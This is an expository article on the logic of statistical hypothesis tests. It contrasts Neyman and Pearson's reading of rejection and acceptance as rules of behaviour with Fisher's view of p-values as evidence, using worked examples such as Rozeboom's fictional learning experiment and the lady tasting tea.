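# Rejecting and accepting hypotheses in statistical tests, and the case for reporting degrees of evidence

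## What a statistical test calculates

A statistical test is a procedure for checking a hypothesis against data that are partly due to chance. A medical researcher might use one to judge whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The analyst works out how the data would vary if the hypothesis were true, then looks at how well the actual data fit that pattern.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave the procedure a form in which the analyst either rejects or accepts the hypothesis. They offered these verdicts as a rule of behaviour and did not use the words in their everyday sense. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, they doubted that a test based on probability could by itself supply "valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did most to popularise tests of significance,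 took a test to measure evidence. Later critics have argued that two verdicts are too coarse for science, and that researchers should report graded evidence, which is a measure, on a scale, of how strongly the data bear on a hypothesis. All sides mostly agree about the arithmetic.

### One experiment, two theories

*The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test* (Rozeboom, 1960) describes a fictional psychology student, Igor Hopewell, who wants to know whether a manipulation helps subjects acquire a habit. The prevailing theory of behaviour implies that it makes no difference, while a rival theory implies that it should raise learning efficiency by 10 points. Hopewell trains one group with the manipulation and a comparable group without it, and the first group does better by an average of 8.5 points.

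That 8.5 is the difference in the sample, d. The true difference, f, which nobody observes, is the average advantage the manipulation would give over an unlimited number of such comparisons. Subjects differ and measurements are imperfect, so a second run of the same experiment would give a different d even though f stayed the same. The standard error is the standard deviation of d across repetitions, and in this experiment it is 5.

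In Rozeboom's version, Hopewell has to estimate the standard error from his own data, so he uses Student's t distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal curve to account for the extra uncertainty. We can simplify this by assuming he knows the standard error is exactly 5. Then d follows the bell-shaped normal curve centred on f, and about two thirds of repetitions would give a d within 5 points of f.

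### From the difference to a p-value

Hopewell chooses to test the prevailing theory's hypothesis, f = 0, which is called the null hypothesis, or H0. The rival, f = 10, is the alternative hypothesis, or H1. The null hypothesis is usually that some effect is zero, but an analyst can test any other value in the same way (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

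Next he needs a test statistic, a number that measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The natural choice is the distance in standard errors:

z = (d − 0) / 5 = 8.5 / 5 = 1.70

The p-value turns this distance into a probability. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, if a stated model holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. On the normal curve, 4.46% of the area lies above 1.70 and the same share lies below −1.70. A large difference in either direction would be a departure from zero, so a two-sided test counts both tails, which gives a p-value of 0.089. If the manipulation does nothing, then, about 9 experiments in 100 would show a difference of 8.5 points or more in either direction. A one-sided test, which counts only differences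 in favour of the manipulation, gives half that, 0.045.

(Rozeboom says that the null hypothesis would produce such a result less than once in ten. That is right on the normal curve. On the t distribution he was using, with 20 degrees of freedom, the two-sided figure is about 0.105.)

The condition "if a stated model holds" covers more than f = 0. The model also includes the bell shape, the standard error of 5, the comparability of the two groups, and assumptions about Hopewell's conduct, such as that he did not run several analyses and report the one he liked. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all these assumptions together. A very small p-value suggests that at least one of them may be wrong, but does not show which. A large one shows only that the data are not unusual under this model, and they might not be unusual under many other models either.

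### The verdict and its error rates

To turn 0.089 into a verdict, Hopewell needs a cut-off, which he has to choose before he sees the data. This cut-off is called the significance level, or alpha, and it is the highest long-run rate of false rejection that the test may have. People often confuse alpha, which is set when the study is designed, with the p-value, which is a result of the analysis, partly because some books call the p-value the "observed significance level".

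For a two-sided test with alpha at 0.05, the cut-offs are z = −1.96 and z = 1.96, which correspond to differences of −9.8 and 9.8 points. The test rejects the null hypothesis for results beyond these cut-offs, which make up the critical region. Hopewell's difference of 8.5 points lies outside that region, so the test does not reject f = 0. Most researchers would call the result non-significant. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, Hopewell accepts the null hypothesis, although they also allowed an analyst to remain in doubt when a result falls outside the critical region.

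He can go wrong in two ways. If f really is 0 and the test rejects it, that is a false rejection, also called a Type I error. If f is not 0 and he accepts that it is, that is a false acceptance, or Type II error, and its probability is beta. Power is 1 minus beta: the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. For f = 10 the calculation runs as follows. Results would then centre on 10, and the test rejects whenever d exceeds 9.8, which is just below the centre, so it rejects slightly more than half the time. (The other half of the critical region, below −9.8, adds almost nothing.)

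| | Test rejects f = 0 | Test does not reject f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| If f is 0 | 0.05 (false rejection) | 0.95 |
| If f is 10 | 0.516 (power) | 0.484 (false acceptance) |

This experiment is weak because, if the rival theory is correct, Hopewell will miss the effect almost as often as he finds it. Researchers conventionally aim for a beta of no more than 0.2 alongside an alpha of 0.05, according to *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026). To get beta down to 0.2 when f = 10, he would have to reduce the standard error to about 3.6, which would take nearly twice as many subjects.

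Power also explains why the critical region is in the tails. Any set of results with a 5% probability under the null hypothesis would give Hopewell a false rejection rate of 5%. He could even choose a narrow band around zero, from roughly −0.3 to 0.3, but he would then reject f = 0 only when the data agreed with it best. Against f = 10, the band's power is below 1%, compared with 52% for the tails.

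A test's power is calculated for one specific alternative. Hopewell's test has a power of 0.17 if the true difference is 5 points and 0.98 if it is 20 points. The hypothesis "f is not 0" includes both of these values and infinitely many others, so it has no single power and gives the data no single probability. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it completely determines the probabilities of the data, as f = 0 and f = 10 do here, and composite if it does not.

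### The reverse probability

Hopewell obtained p = 0.089 by assuming that f is 0 and calculating how often such data would then occur. Reading it as a 9% chance that the manipulation does nothing is an easy but basic mistake. Greenland and colleagues object that a probability deduced from a set of assumptions can hardly be the probability of those assumptions. Wasserstein and Lazar likewise describe the p-value as a statement about data in relation to a hypothesis, not about the hypothesis itself.

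The probability of the data given a hypothesis can differ greatly from the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Lakens, in *Error control*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. In some places half of the people in hospital with the disease had been vaccinated, but the vaccine could still have worked well. If nine in ten people in such a place had taken it, the vaccinated group was nine times as large as the unvaccinated group but produced the same number of patients, so a vaccinated person had a ninth of an unvaccinated person's risk. Nobody can calculate the chance that a vaccinated person becomes a patient from the chance that a patient is vaccinated, or the reverse, without knowing how many people took the vaccine.

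The share of rejections that are false depends on how often the null hypothesis is true, as well as on alpha and power. Lakens imagines 200 studies, each with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, where the null hypothesis is true in exactly half. On average, the 100 true null hypotheses produce 5 false rejections and the 100 real effects produce 80 correct ones, so 5 of the 85 rejections, or 5.9%, are false. This is close to alpha only by coincidence. If only 20 of the 200 studies concerned a real effect, with the same alpha and power, there would be an average of 9 false rejections and 16 correct ones, and 36% of the rejections would be false. A single experiment's p-value doesn't show how often the hypotheses were true to begin with.

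The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability that someone gives it before taking the data into account, and the posterior probability is the one they give it afterwards. Much of the statistics that researchers learn uses neither, because in conventional, or frequentist, methods a probability describes how often data would occur under a model and is not assigned to hypotheses.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. When the data can take any value on a continuous scale, the ratio uses the height of each hypothesis's probability curve at the observed value instead. Hopewell's 8.5 is 1.7 standard errors from 0 but only 0.3 from 10. At 8.5, the curve centred on 10 is about 4.1 times as high as the curve centred on 0, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.1 in favour of f = 10.

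The likelihood ratio uses only the result that occurred, whereas the p-value also counts more extreme results that did not occur. The ratio compares probabilities of the data, because statisticians use "likelihood" to mean the probability of the data given a value of f, not the probability of that value. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio multiplies whatever odds a person started with, so a ratio of 4.1 makes f = 10 about four times as probable as f = 0 only if the two were equally probable beforehand.

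### What "reject" and "accept" could mean

Hopewell's test has not rejected f = 0. He or a reader of his dissertation might interpret this in at least four ways.

- A belief. To reject a hypothesis is to conclude that it is false, and to accept it is to conclude that it is true. Etz (2014), in *are all significance tests*, collects a number of textbook accounts of testing, and one of them, by Siegel and Castellan, comes near to this reading. Faced with a result that would be improbable under the null hypothesis, it says, we may explain the result "by deciding that the null hypothesis is false".
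- An action. Neyman wrote in a 1950 textbook, which Etz also quotes, that accepting a hypothesis "means only to take action A rather than action B". A school that accepts f = 0 in this sense carries on teaching without the manipulation, whatever its staff believe. Philosophers call this a behavioural account of acceptance. Levi, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, argued that modern statistics is compatible with it but does not require it.
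- A recorded claim. The researcher enters "the manipulation has an effect" into the literature, or declines to, as a tentative statement that other people can contest. Tunç, Tunç and Lakens, in *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims based on statistical hypothesis*, tests, defend yes-or-no claims of this kind.
- A note of where a number fell. On this reading "not rejected at 5%" is shorthand for the fact that 1.70 lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

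Writers do not always keep to one of these, even within a sentence. A 1970 definition by Remington and Schork, again in Etz's collection, describes a test as a way of investigating the "truth or falseness" of a hypothesis, then bases the verdict on the region the test statistic falls into. "Accept" and "reject" also need not be opposites. Snedecor and Cochran, whose textbook taught several generations of researchers, held that a non-significant result shows only that the null hypothesis is "tenable", which is a much weaker conclusion than that it is true.

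The calculation alone justifies only one of these meanings, the note of where the number fell. The others need information beyond a difference of 8.5 and a standard error of 5. A sensible choice of action depends on how bad each mistake would be. A policy of recording claims depends on how many wrong ones researchers in a field will tolerate. Belief, if it is to follow the probability of the hypothesis, needs a prior probability, and people can disagree about that before the experiment begins.

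## Neyman and Pearson: a test as a rule for acting

Neyman and Pearson began their 1933 paper with a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel, over whether one could use probability to test a hypothesis. One example was a group of stars that look close together from the earth. They may belong to one system, or they may be very far apart and merely lie in nearly the same direction. The usual method was to calculate the probability that chance would produce such a grouping, and to treat a very small probability as a sign that chance was not responsible. Bertrand thought no test of this kind could give reliable results, but Borel thought the method could work if the analyst based it on a feature of the data that was in some way remarkable.

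Neyman and Pearson suspected that the two men had different questions in mind. If the purpose of a test is to reveal whether these particular stars form a system, they agreed with Bertrand. A small probability under chance is not by itself evidence of some other cause. The angle between two stars can take any value on a continuous scale, so every exact value has a probability of zero, including the most ordinary ones. The same is true of Hopewell's learning experiment. A difference of exactly 8.5 points has zero probability if f = 0, but so does a difference of exactly 0. Counting all the results "at least as extreme" gets rid of the zero, but someone still has to say why those results are the extreme ones. (They made an exception for certainty: anyone who draws a black ball from a bag knows that the bag contained one.)

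Neyman and Pearson then changed the question, writing that "without hoping to know whether each separate hypothesis is true or false", we may look for rules of behaviour that will not lead us wrong too often in the long run. Such a rule might be to calculate a number x from the data, reject the hypothesis if x is above a fixed cut-off, and accept it otherwise. We cannot learn from the rule whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, but it is often possible to prove that people who follow it will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will reject false ones often enough. In that sense Borel was right that efficient tests exist, and the remaining task was to find the most efficient.

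Neyman and Pearson are less strict about the choice between accepting and rejecting than their paper's reputation suggests. They let an analyst remain in doubt, and they observe that in practice people accept and reject hypotheses with varying degrees of confidence. They don't explain how to measure that confidence or what a person in doubt should do. Neither is necessary for the mathematics that follows, which only divides the possible results into a region for rejection and the rest.

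### The balance between the errors

An investigator can rarely rule out both false rejection and false acceptance, and reducing the risk of one usually increases the risk of the other. Neyman and Pearson compared this with Laplace's problem of how many judges on a court should have to vote guilty before it convicts. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but frees more of the guilty. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and current ethical views about punishment. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks of the two errors, but Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance them.

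Hopewell has a choice of this kind. If he rejects f = 0 whenever the observed difference d exceeds some cut-off, each possible cut-off gives him a different pair of error rates.

| Reject f = 0 when d exceeds | False rejection, if f is 0 | False acceptance, if f is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 6.41 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 8.22 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 11.63 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

A school that could adopt the manipulation at no cost might prefer the first row, since a useless change would do little harm and missing a gain of 10 points would be a real loss. If the change meant retraining every teacher, the last row might be sensible, even though the school would then miss the gain more than half the time.

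### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

An analyst can easily control false rejections by making the critical region as small as he likes. But countless regions have the same alpha, and before 1933 statisticians often chose among them by what Neyman and Pearson called "a happy intuition".

An analyst who chose a test by intuition could fail to reject a false null hypothesis more often than necessary. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, an analyst has five observations from a normal population whose mean is known, and wants to know whether the standard deviation is larger than the null hypothesis states. With alpha at 0.01, a test that measures the spread around the known mean will miss a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, compared with 49% for a test that measures the spread around the sample's own average. Both tests have the same rate of false rejection, so the better test is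 the one that makes fewer errors of the second kind.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best region when both hypotheses are simple, as f = 0 and f = 10 are. Write p0(x) for the probability (or density) of a result x under the null hypothesis and p1(x) for the same thing under the alternative. Then, among all tests with a given alpha, the most powerful is the one that rejects the null hypothesis when

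p1(x) / p0(x) > c

where c is the constant that makes the false rejection rate equal to alpha. The quantity on the left is the likelihood ratio.

Shalizi (2009), in *The Shadow Price of Power*, explains the lemma in terms of costs and benefits. The cost of adding a result to the critical region is its probability under the null hypothesis, which uses up some of alpha. The benefit is its probability under the alternative, which adds to power. Alpha is like a fixed budget, so the best strategy is to add the results with the most benefit per unit of cost until alpha is used up. The lemma therefore uses the ratio of the two probabilities rather than their difference.

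The proof compares the lemma's region with any rival region that has the same alpha. Let A be the set of results only in the lemma's region, and B the set of results only in the rival. A and B are equally probable under the null hypothesis, because the two regions have the same total probability and share the rest of their results. Every result in A has a likelihood ratio above c, and every result in B has a ratio of c or less. So the probability of A under the alternative is at least c times the probability that A and B each have under the null, while the probability of B is at most c times it. The rival therefore cannot have more power than the lemma's region.

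### One result, two tests

In Hopewell's experiment, with a standard error of 5, the likelihood ratio of f = 10 to f = 0 is e^(0.4d − 2). This ratio rises with d, so rejecting when it is large is the same as rejecting when d is large. An alpha of 0.05 puts the cut-off at 1.645 standard errors, or 8.22 points, where the ratio is about 3.6. If the rival theory is right and f = 10, this one-sided test has a power of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the two-sided test.

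This swap gives the one-sided test its extra power. Half of the two-sided test's 5% chance of wrongly rejecting f = 0 comes from differences below −9.8. Those results are at least 370 times less probable if f = 10 than if f = 0, so they add only about 0.00004 to the power. The one-sided test replaces them with differences between 8.22 and 9.8, which also have a 2.5% chance of occurring if f = 0 but add 0.12 to the power.

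Hopewell's difference of 8.5 points lies in that strip, so the one-sided test rejects f = 0 and the two-sided test accepts it, even though both use the same difference and the same significance level.

This is not a contradiction if the tests are rules of behaviour. Two airports can have different wind limits for closing a runway, so one may close while the other stays open without their managers disagreeing about the wind. Hopewell's two tests also suit different purposes. The one-sided region is the most powerful against every positive value of f, not just 10, so he doesn't need to know how large the improvement might be or assign prior probabilities to the possibilities. But it is nearly useless for detecting harm. If the manipulation lowered learning by 10 points, the one-sided test would reject f = 0 about once in 7,500 experiments, while the two-sided test would reject it 52% of the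 time. As Neyman and Pearson pointed out, no single region is best against alternatives on both sides. Someone who would act differently on learning of harm therefore has a reason to use the two-sided test, even though it has less power against improvements.

He has to choose the test before seeing the result. If he ran both tests and rejected the hypothesis if either test did, he would in effect be following a different rule, with a false rejection rate of 7.5%. If he always used a one-sided test in the direction of the observed difference, the rate would be 10%.

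The two verdicts are compatible because neither is a statement about f. Hopewell would have two incompatible conclusions if "reject" meant that f = 0 is false, or even that the data are evidence against it, and "accept" meant the opposite.

### Acts of will

Neyman held to the behavioural reading and built a philosophy of science around it. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), he divided the last stage of research into three activities. Scientists imagine several hypotheses that might explain what they have observed. They deduce the consequences of each and compare these with the data. Then they decide to do something, even if only to adopt a certain attitude towards the hypotheses. He called this decision "an act of will".

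Neyman agreed that the deductions were reasoning, but denied that the decision was. A p-value below 0.01 does not entail that the null hypothesis is false, since a true null hypothesis produces such a value in about one experiment in a hundred. A scientist who then treats the hypothesis as false is taking a calculated risk, and Neyman thought that even Fisher took this risk in his worked examples, without weighing the consequences of error. Neyman therefore considered "inductive reasoning" a misnomer and preferred "inductive behaviour", a term he had introduced in 1937.

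An action in this sense need not be commercial or even practical. Neyman and his colleagues Elizabeth Scott and C. D. Shane compared photographs of galaxies with a model of a universe that does not expand. The fit was poor, and they more or less abandoned the model. They then decided to try it again with different assumptions about observational error, which required a new programme of observations. Neyman described both steps as acts of will. He saw the same pattern in a decision about whether to use the Salk polio vaccine.

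Neyman's opponents wanted a formula to regulate belief. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed Bayes' rule, with prior probabilities he had devised for the purpose. Fisher rejected that approach and offered measures of his own. Neyman thought beliefs were too personal for any formula to regulate, and that arguing over which formula to adopt was fruitless. He also denied that beliefs alone determine actions. When he took a pleasure trip by aeroplane, he was firmly convinced that it would not end in an accident, but he bought insurance because of the consequences an accident would have.

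He objected to statisticians inventing prior probabilities that the problem did not supply and then imposing them on the method's users, not to Bayes' rule itself.

The insurance example shows that being convinced of something does not settle what to do, but it doesn't show that we can manage without degrees of belief. One traveller may put the chance of a crash at one in a thousand and another at one in ten million. Both are convinced that they will arrive, but it would be odd if both would pay the same premium. Neyman partly allowed for this, because he expected each scientist to choose the rule that suited his own preferences and beliefs, as long as nobody laid down a universal standard for how belief should guide that choice.

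The mathematician Abraham Wald extended the theory to problems with any number of possible actions. His decision functions assign an action to every possible result. Neyman proposed to judge such a function by how often it would lead to each action in each possible state of the world. For a vaccine, this includes how often the function would lead to mass vaccination if the vaccine were dangerously toxic, and how often it would lead to abandoning a vaccine that protects 95% of children. Lehmann (1995) points out in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* that Wald adopted the term "inductive behaviour" in his 1950 book.

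Wald's theory also lets the investigator put a number on the loss from each mistake. One of his criteria, minimax, picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. If Hopewell's two errors are equally bad, and f is either 0 or 10, the minimax cut-off is 5 points, which gives a 16% chance of error whichever value is true. The conventional 5% test, with its cut-off at 8.22, is the minimax choice only if the loss from a false rejection is about seven times the loss from a false acceptance. That ratio cannot be derived mathematically. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, accepted that deducing the rules is a problem for mathematics, while defining success is subjective.

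### Deciding to and deciding that

Neyman sometimes treated test results as evidence in his own research papers. In 1961 he and three co-authors tested whether clusters of galaxies were stable, and reported "strong evidence" that at least some were not. They put the chance of error in asserting this at less than one in a hundred. Lehmann quotes the passage and concludes that Neyman went too far when he denied that a test has any bearing on what we know.

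Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, argued that one body of mathematics had acquired two interpretations. On the behavioural one, a decision is literally a decision *to* do something. His example is a lamp manufacturer who regards a batch with 4% defective lamps as good and one with 10% as bad, and who sells a batch if a random sample of 25 contains fewer than three defectives. The error rates tell the manufacturer what to expect from this policy. (It is not a very good one. It withholds about 8% of the good batches and sells about 54% of the bad ones.)

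On the evidential interpretation, the scientist decides *that* a hypothesis is true or has strong support. A geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked is reporting the strength of her evidence, not deciding whether to ship or withhold something. Birnbaum thought that the word "reject" was an inadequate report without the alternative hypothesis and both error rates. He judged a rejection of H1 in favour of H2 to be "very strong" evidence when the error rates were 0.01 and 0.2. A test with error rates of 0.5 and 0.5 was worthless, because a coin toss would do as well.

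He based these judgements on what he called the confidence concept. Under this concept, a sound method should seldom find strong evidence for H2 over H1 when H1 is true, and should find it much more often when H2 is true.

This reading allows for the doubt that Neyman and Pearson mentioned but left out of their mathematics. Birnbaum described tests with three outcomes. Using one, Hopewell could report strong evidence for f = 10 if d is above 8.22, strong evidence for f = 0 if d is below 1.78, and weak or neutral evidence in between. Whichever hypothesis were true, he would reach the right conclusion 64% of the time, reach the wrong one 5% of the time, and remain in doubt the other 31%. More boundaries would give him a finer scale, but Birnbaum acknowledged that the theory does not determine how many there should be or where they should go.

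Birnbaum found both an evidential and a behavioural reading in the 1933 paper. Pearson, commenting on a draft of Birnbaum's article in 1974, wrote that his own outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential, but that the mathematics had led to rules which "on the face of things" suggested a behavioural reading. He had already distanced himself from the behavioural reading in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* (1955). There he claimed the "original heresy" of the theory, the introduction of alternative hypotheses, as his own, but he ended the article by leaving inductive behaviour to Neyman.

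Birnbaum wanted the distinction partly to defend against the Bayesian statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage, who had based an argument for Bayesian methods on how a rational person should choose between tests with different error rates. Birnbaum replied that their assumptions suited actions but not evidence. For example, a researcher might reasonably prefer error rates of 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.1 and 0, because the first pair guarantees strong evidence whichever way the test comes out.

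Pratt (1977), in *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's 'confidence concept'*, answered that this defence also damages what it is meant to protect, because if an argument about actions cannot discredit the ordinary use of tests in research, a theory about actions cannot support it either. That seems right as far as it goes. The lemma proves that a test has the lowest possible rate of false acceptance for its alpha, but showing that such a test is a good guide to the evidence takes a further argument. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, concluded with regret that the Neyman–Pearson theory was not a reasonable theory of inference and was useful as a decision theory only in very restricted circumstances.

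### The single case

Hopewell ran one experiment and found a difference of 8.5 points. The 5% describes the rule he followed, not this particular rejection, so why should he care about it?

Pearson asked the same question in a 1947 paper, which Mayo (1992) discusses at length in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* A low error rate is obviously valuable in routine work, where people make the same sort of decision repeatedly. But Pearson also described an isolated trial of two types of naval shell, in which two of twelve shells of one type and five of eight of the other failed to pierce an armour plate. If a statistician says what would happen in many such trials, a practical man will answer that nobody will ever repeat this one.

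One reply is that the long run doesn't have to consist of repetitions of the same trial. Someone who applies 5% tests to shells this year and to something else the next will still, over a career, reject no more than about 5% of the true null hypotheses he tests. This is a good reason for a journal or a regulator to insist on such a rule. It also gives Hopewell a reason to adopt the rule, but he can't work out from this error rate how far to trust the test's conclusion about his current result.

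A variation on his experiment, of a kind long familiar to statisticians, shows the gap. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he gets enough subjects for a standard error of 2.5 or only enough for a standard error of 5, and he knows which before he analyses the data. If he used a 5% one-sided test in either case, his overall power against f = 10 would be 0.81. He can raise it to 0.85 by applying the lemma, which gives cut-offs of 5.46 points for the large study and 6.85 for the small one. His overall rate of false rejection is still 5%, but the rate is now 1.4% in the large study and 8.5% in the small one. If he ends up with the small study, the justification for running an 8.5% risk is that he would have been stricter had the coin landed the other way.

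As Neyman could point out, Hopewell is free to prefer the rule with 5% in each case. But he would presumably prefer it because he wants an error rate that applies to the study he actually carried out, and long-run performance across both studies gives him no reason to want that.

The verdict also leaves out much of what the data show. The difference of 8.5 points is about four times as probable if f = 10 as if f = 0. Suppose one reader learns only that the original one-sided test rejected f = 0, an outcome about 13 times as probable if f = 10 as if f = 0. Another learns only that the two-sided test accepted f = 0, an outcome about twice as probable if f = 0 as if f = 10. Tests with excellent error rates can therefore lead one reader to overestimate the evidence for f = 10 over f = 0 and another to think the evidence favors f = 0.

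Two ways of analysing the shell trial gave p-values of 0.052 and 0.025, on opposite sides of the 5% line. Pearson himself thought that both raised considerable doubts about whether the two types of shell were equally good, and that no responsible statistician would follow an automatic rule in such a case. He gave two possible reasons why people use long-run probabilities for isolated experiments, and declined to choose between them. Imagining repetitions might help people to think clearly, or they might simply be content with a low rate of error over many investigations.

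Mayo argues that the first answer fits his practice better, and offers an analogy. A student passes an examination with 65%. If students who know only a fifth of the material would very often score that much, the pass is poor evidence that this student knows most of it. The frequency concerns other sittings of the examination, real or imagined, but it bears on how to interpret this student's result. Mayo and Spanos later made this the main purpose of error rates in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006), where they use them to judge how severely a test has probed a hypothesis.

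This is a more convincing answer to Hopewell than the promise of a good average over his career. It gives him a reason to consider what his method would have produced if f were 0, even if he never runs another experiment. But it treats an error rate as information about the particular hypothesis being tested, and Neyman and Pearson adopted rules of behaviour in 1933 because they doubted that a test could provide such information.

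## Fisher: a test as evidence against one hypothesis

Fisher believed that a small p-value was evidence against the null hypothesis in the experiment at hand. He thought a scientist could use it without imagining a long series of similar experiments or specifying an alternative hypothesis.

In his best-known example, Fisher imagined a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), which reprints a chapter of his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, the experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four made each way. She knows that there are four of each kind and has to say which are which. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone with no such ability would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. If the lady does it, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and Fisher would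 admit her claim. Sixteen of the 70 choices get three of each kind right. If she makes one of these, the p-value is 17/70, or 0.24, because Fisher also counted the perfect score, which would have been better still.

The null hypothesis is that the order of pouring has no influence on her judgements. The cups will also differ in thickness, temperature and the strength of the tea, and no experimenter can eliminate every difference. Fisher's solution was to choose at random which four cups got the milk first. If the null hypothesis is true, the four cups she picks then have exactly 1 chance in 70 of being those four, whatever her reasons for picking them. This probability follows from the random assignment, whereas Hopewell had to assume a bell curve and a standard error.

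Fisher stated no alternative hypothesis, but he seems to have had one in mind. A lady who gets every cup wrong has also separated the two kinds perfectly, and that result has the same 1/70 probability as getting every cup right. Fisher's calculation treats it as the worst possible score because she claimed she could say which kind was which. Hopewell has a similar choice between counting one tail or two. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, quotes Fisher's reply to a correspondent who asked about this in 1951. Fisher wrote that a research worker already knows which observation has attracted his attention, and needs an answer to the question "ought I to take any notice of that?" That may often be so, but two competent workers could have different questions in mind about Hopewell's 8.5 points, and one would report a p-value of 0.089 and the other 0.045.

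### A rare event or a false hypothesis

In another book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), Fisher argued that a small p-value counts against a hypothesis because either something exceptionally rare has happened or the hypothesis is not true. His example was a cluster of stars, the same kind of problem that Bertrand and Borel had disagreed about. In the tea experiment, if the lady sorts all eight cups correctly, either she has had luck that comes once in 70 trials or the order of pouring did influence her judgements.

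This is true, but it doesn't show which of the two happened or how probable each is. A result refutes a hypothesis if it could not occur under that hypothesis, but not if it would occur once in 70 trials.

Suppose a man claims he can sort the cups from the next room with a pendulum, and he also gets all eight right. His p-value is also 1/70, and the same disjunction applies to him. Before the test, someone might have given the lady a 50% chance of being able to taste the difference, and assumed that she would make no mistakes if she could. That person should now put the chance that she was only lucky at 1 in 71. If the same person had given the pendulum 1 chance in 100,000 of working perfectly, and otherwise put any success down to luck, they should still put the chance that the man was only lucky at more than 99.9%.

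Fisher would have objected to these prior probabilities, but he agreed that a test does not give the probability of a hypothesis. He wrote in a 1955 letter that a test "leads to no probability statement in the real world" but changes the investigator's attitude to the hypothesis. *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) quotes this letter and Fisher's description of the significance level as a measure of the "rational grounds for the disbelief" that a test produces. Fisher gave no rule for how much the attitude should change. His position is easiest to defend if the p-value measures only what this one experiment contributes, and the investigator has other grounds for believing the claim about taste and doubting the one about pendulums.

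Even then, a result's rarity under one hypothesis can be a poor guide to whether that hypothesis is false. Suppose Hopewell had found a difference of 11 points, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.028 if f = 0, and the only other possible value of f was −10. Anyone who rejected f = 0 would have to accept a hypothesis that makes the result about 600 times less probable. The disjunction is still true, but the result is a rare event even if f = 0 is false.

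Fisher could reply that Hopewell should reject both values and look for another explanation, such as a mistake in the scoring. This is an advantage of his approach, because a test without an alternative can show that the data fit none of the theories anyone has thought of, whereas choosing between two listed hypotheses always means selecting one of them.

Fisher thought that in some problems he could get a probability for a hypothesis without a prior. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) analysed a study of criminals who had a twin of the same sex. Of 13 identical twins of criminals, 10 had also been convicted, compared with 2 of 17 fraternal twins. If the causes of conviction were the same in both groups, a difference this large in that direction would arise about once in 2,150 trials. He found that the data also contradicted, at the 1% level, any hypothesis that the odds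 of conviction were less than about twice as high for identical twins as for fraternal twins. He said this was not a probability statement about the odds, but that if the data had been continuous, it would have been equivalent to one, of a kind he called fiducial probability.

Hopewell's data are continuous, so we can try this on them. Before the experiment, there is a 4.5% chance that the observed difference will exceed the true difference, f, by 8.5 points or more, whatever f is. When we substitute the observed difference of 8.5, this becomes a 4.5% chance that f is zero or less, so the one-sided p-value has become the probability of a hypothesis.

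Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, objected to this substitution. A normal variable X with a mean of zero has a probability of one half of being negative. If we then observe that X is 1.72, we can't substitute that value and say that 1.72 has a probability of one half of being negative. In Hopewell's case, the 4.5% describes how d varies around a fixed f, and once d is fixed at 8.5, nothing in the statement varies. Bayes' rule would give the same 4.5% if we began by treating all values of f as equally plausible, but that assumption is a prior, and a strange one for Hopewell, since under the prevailing theory f = 0. Lehmann remarks that most statisticians have found the fiducial argument hard to follow.

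### Why Fisher never accepted a null hypothesis

In 1935 H. J. Buchanan-Wollaston, a naturalist at an English fisheries laboratory, complained in *Nature* that British researchers used a single test to show both that one hypothesis was untrue and that its reverse was true. He pointed out that if a sample does not differ significantly from a normal distribution, a great many other distributions would fit it too. Inman reprints his letter and the replies.

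Fisher agreed with him. He wrote that tests can reject hypotheses that the data contradict, but "they are never capable of establishing them as certainly true". He then criticized Neyman and Pearson without naming them. They had called accepting a false hypothesis an error of the second kind, but Fisher thought only people who misunderstand tests make this mistake. If Hopewell ignores a non-significant result, he has not accepted any hypothesis, so he cannot have accepted a false one.

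Karl Pearson, Egon's father, thought it illogical to say that a test could show a hypothesis to be false but never show one to be true, because if a hypothesis is false then its reverse is true. He thought a test could do neither, unless the observed result was impossible under the hypothesis. In his view, a test measured how well a curve described the data. He took an example from the astronomer James Jeans, who had compared the orbits of 116 double stars with a theoretical distribution. The p-value was below one in a million for the full set, but 0.79 for the 83 stars with the least elongated orbits. Pearson concluded that the theory described the full set badly and the smaller set reasonably well, and he declined to call it true or false in either case.

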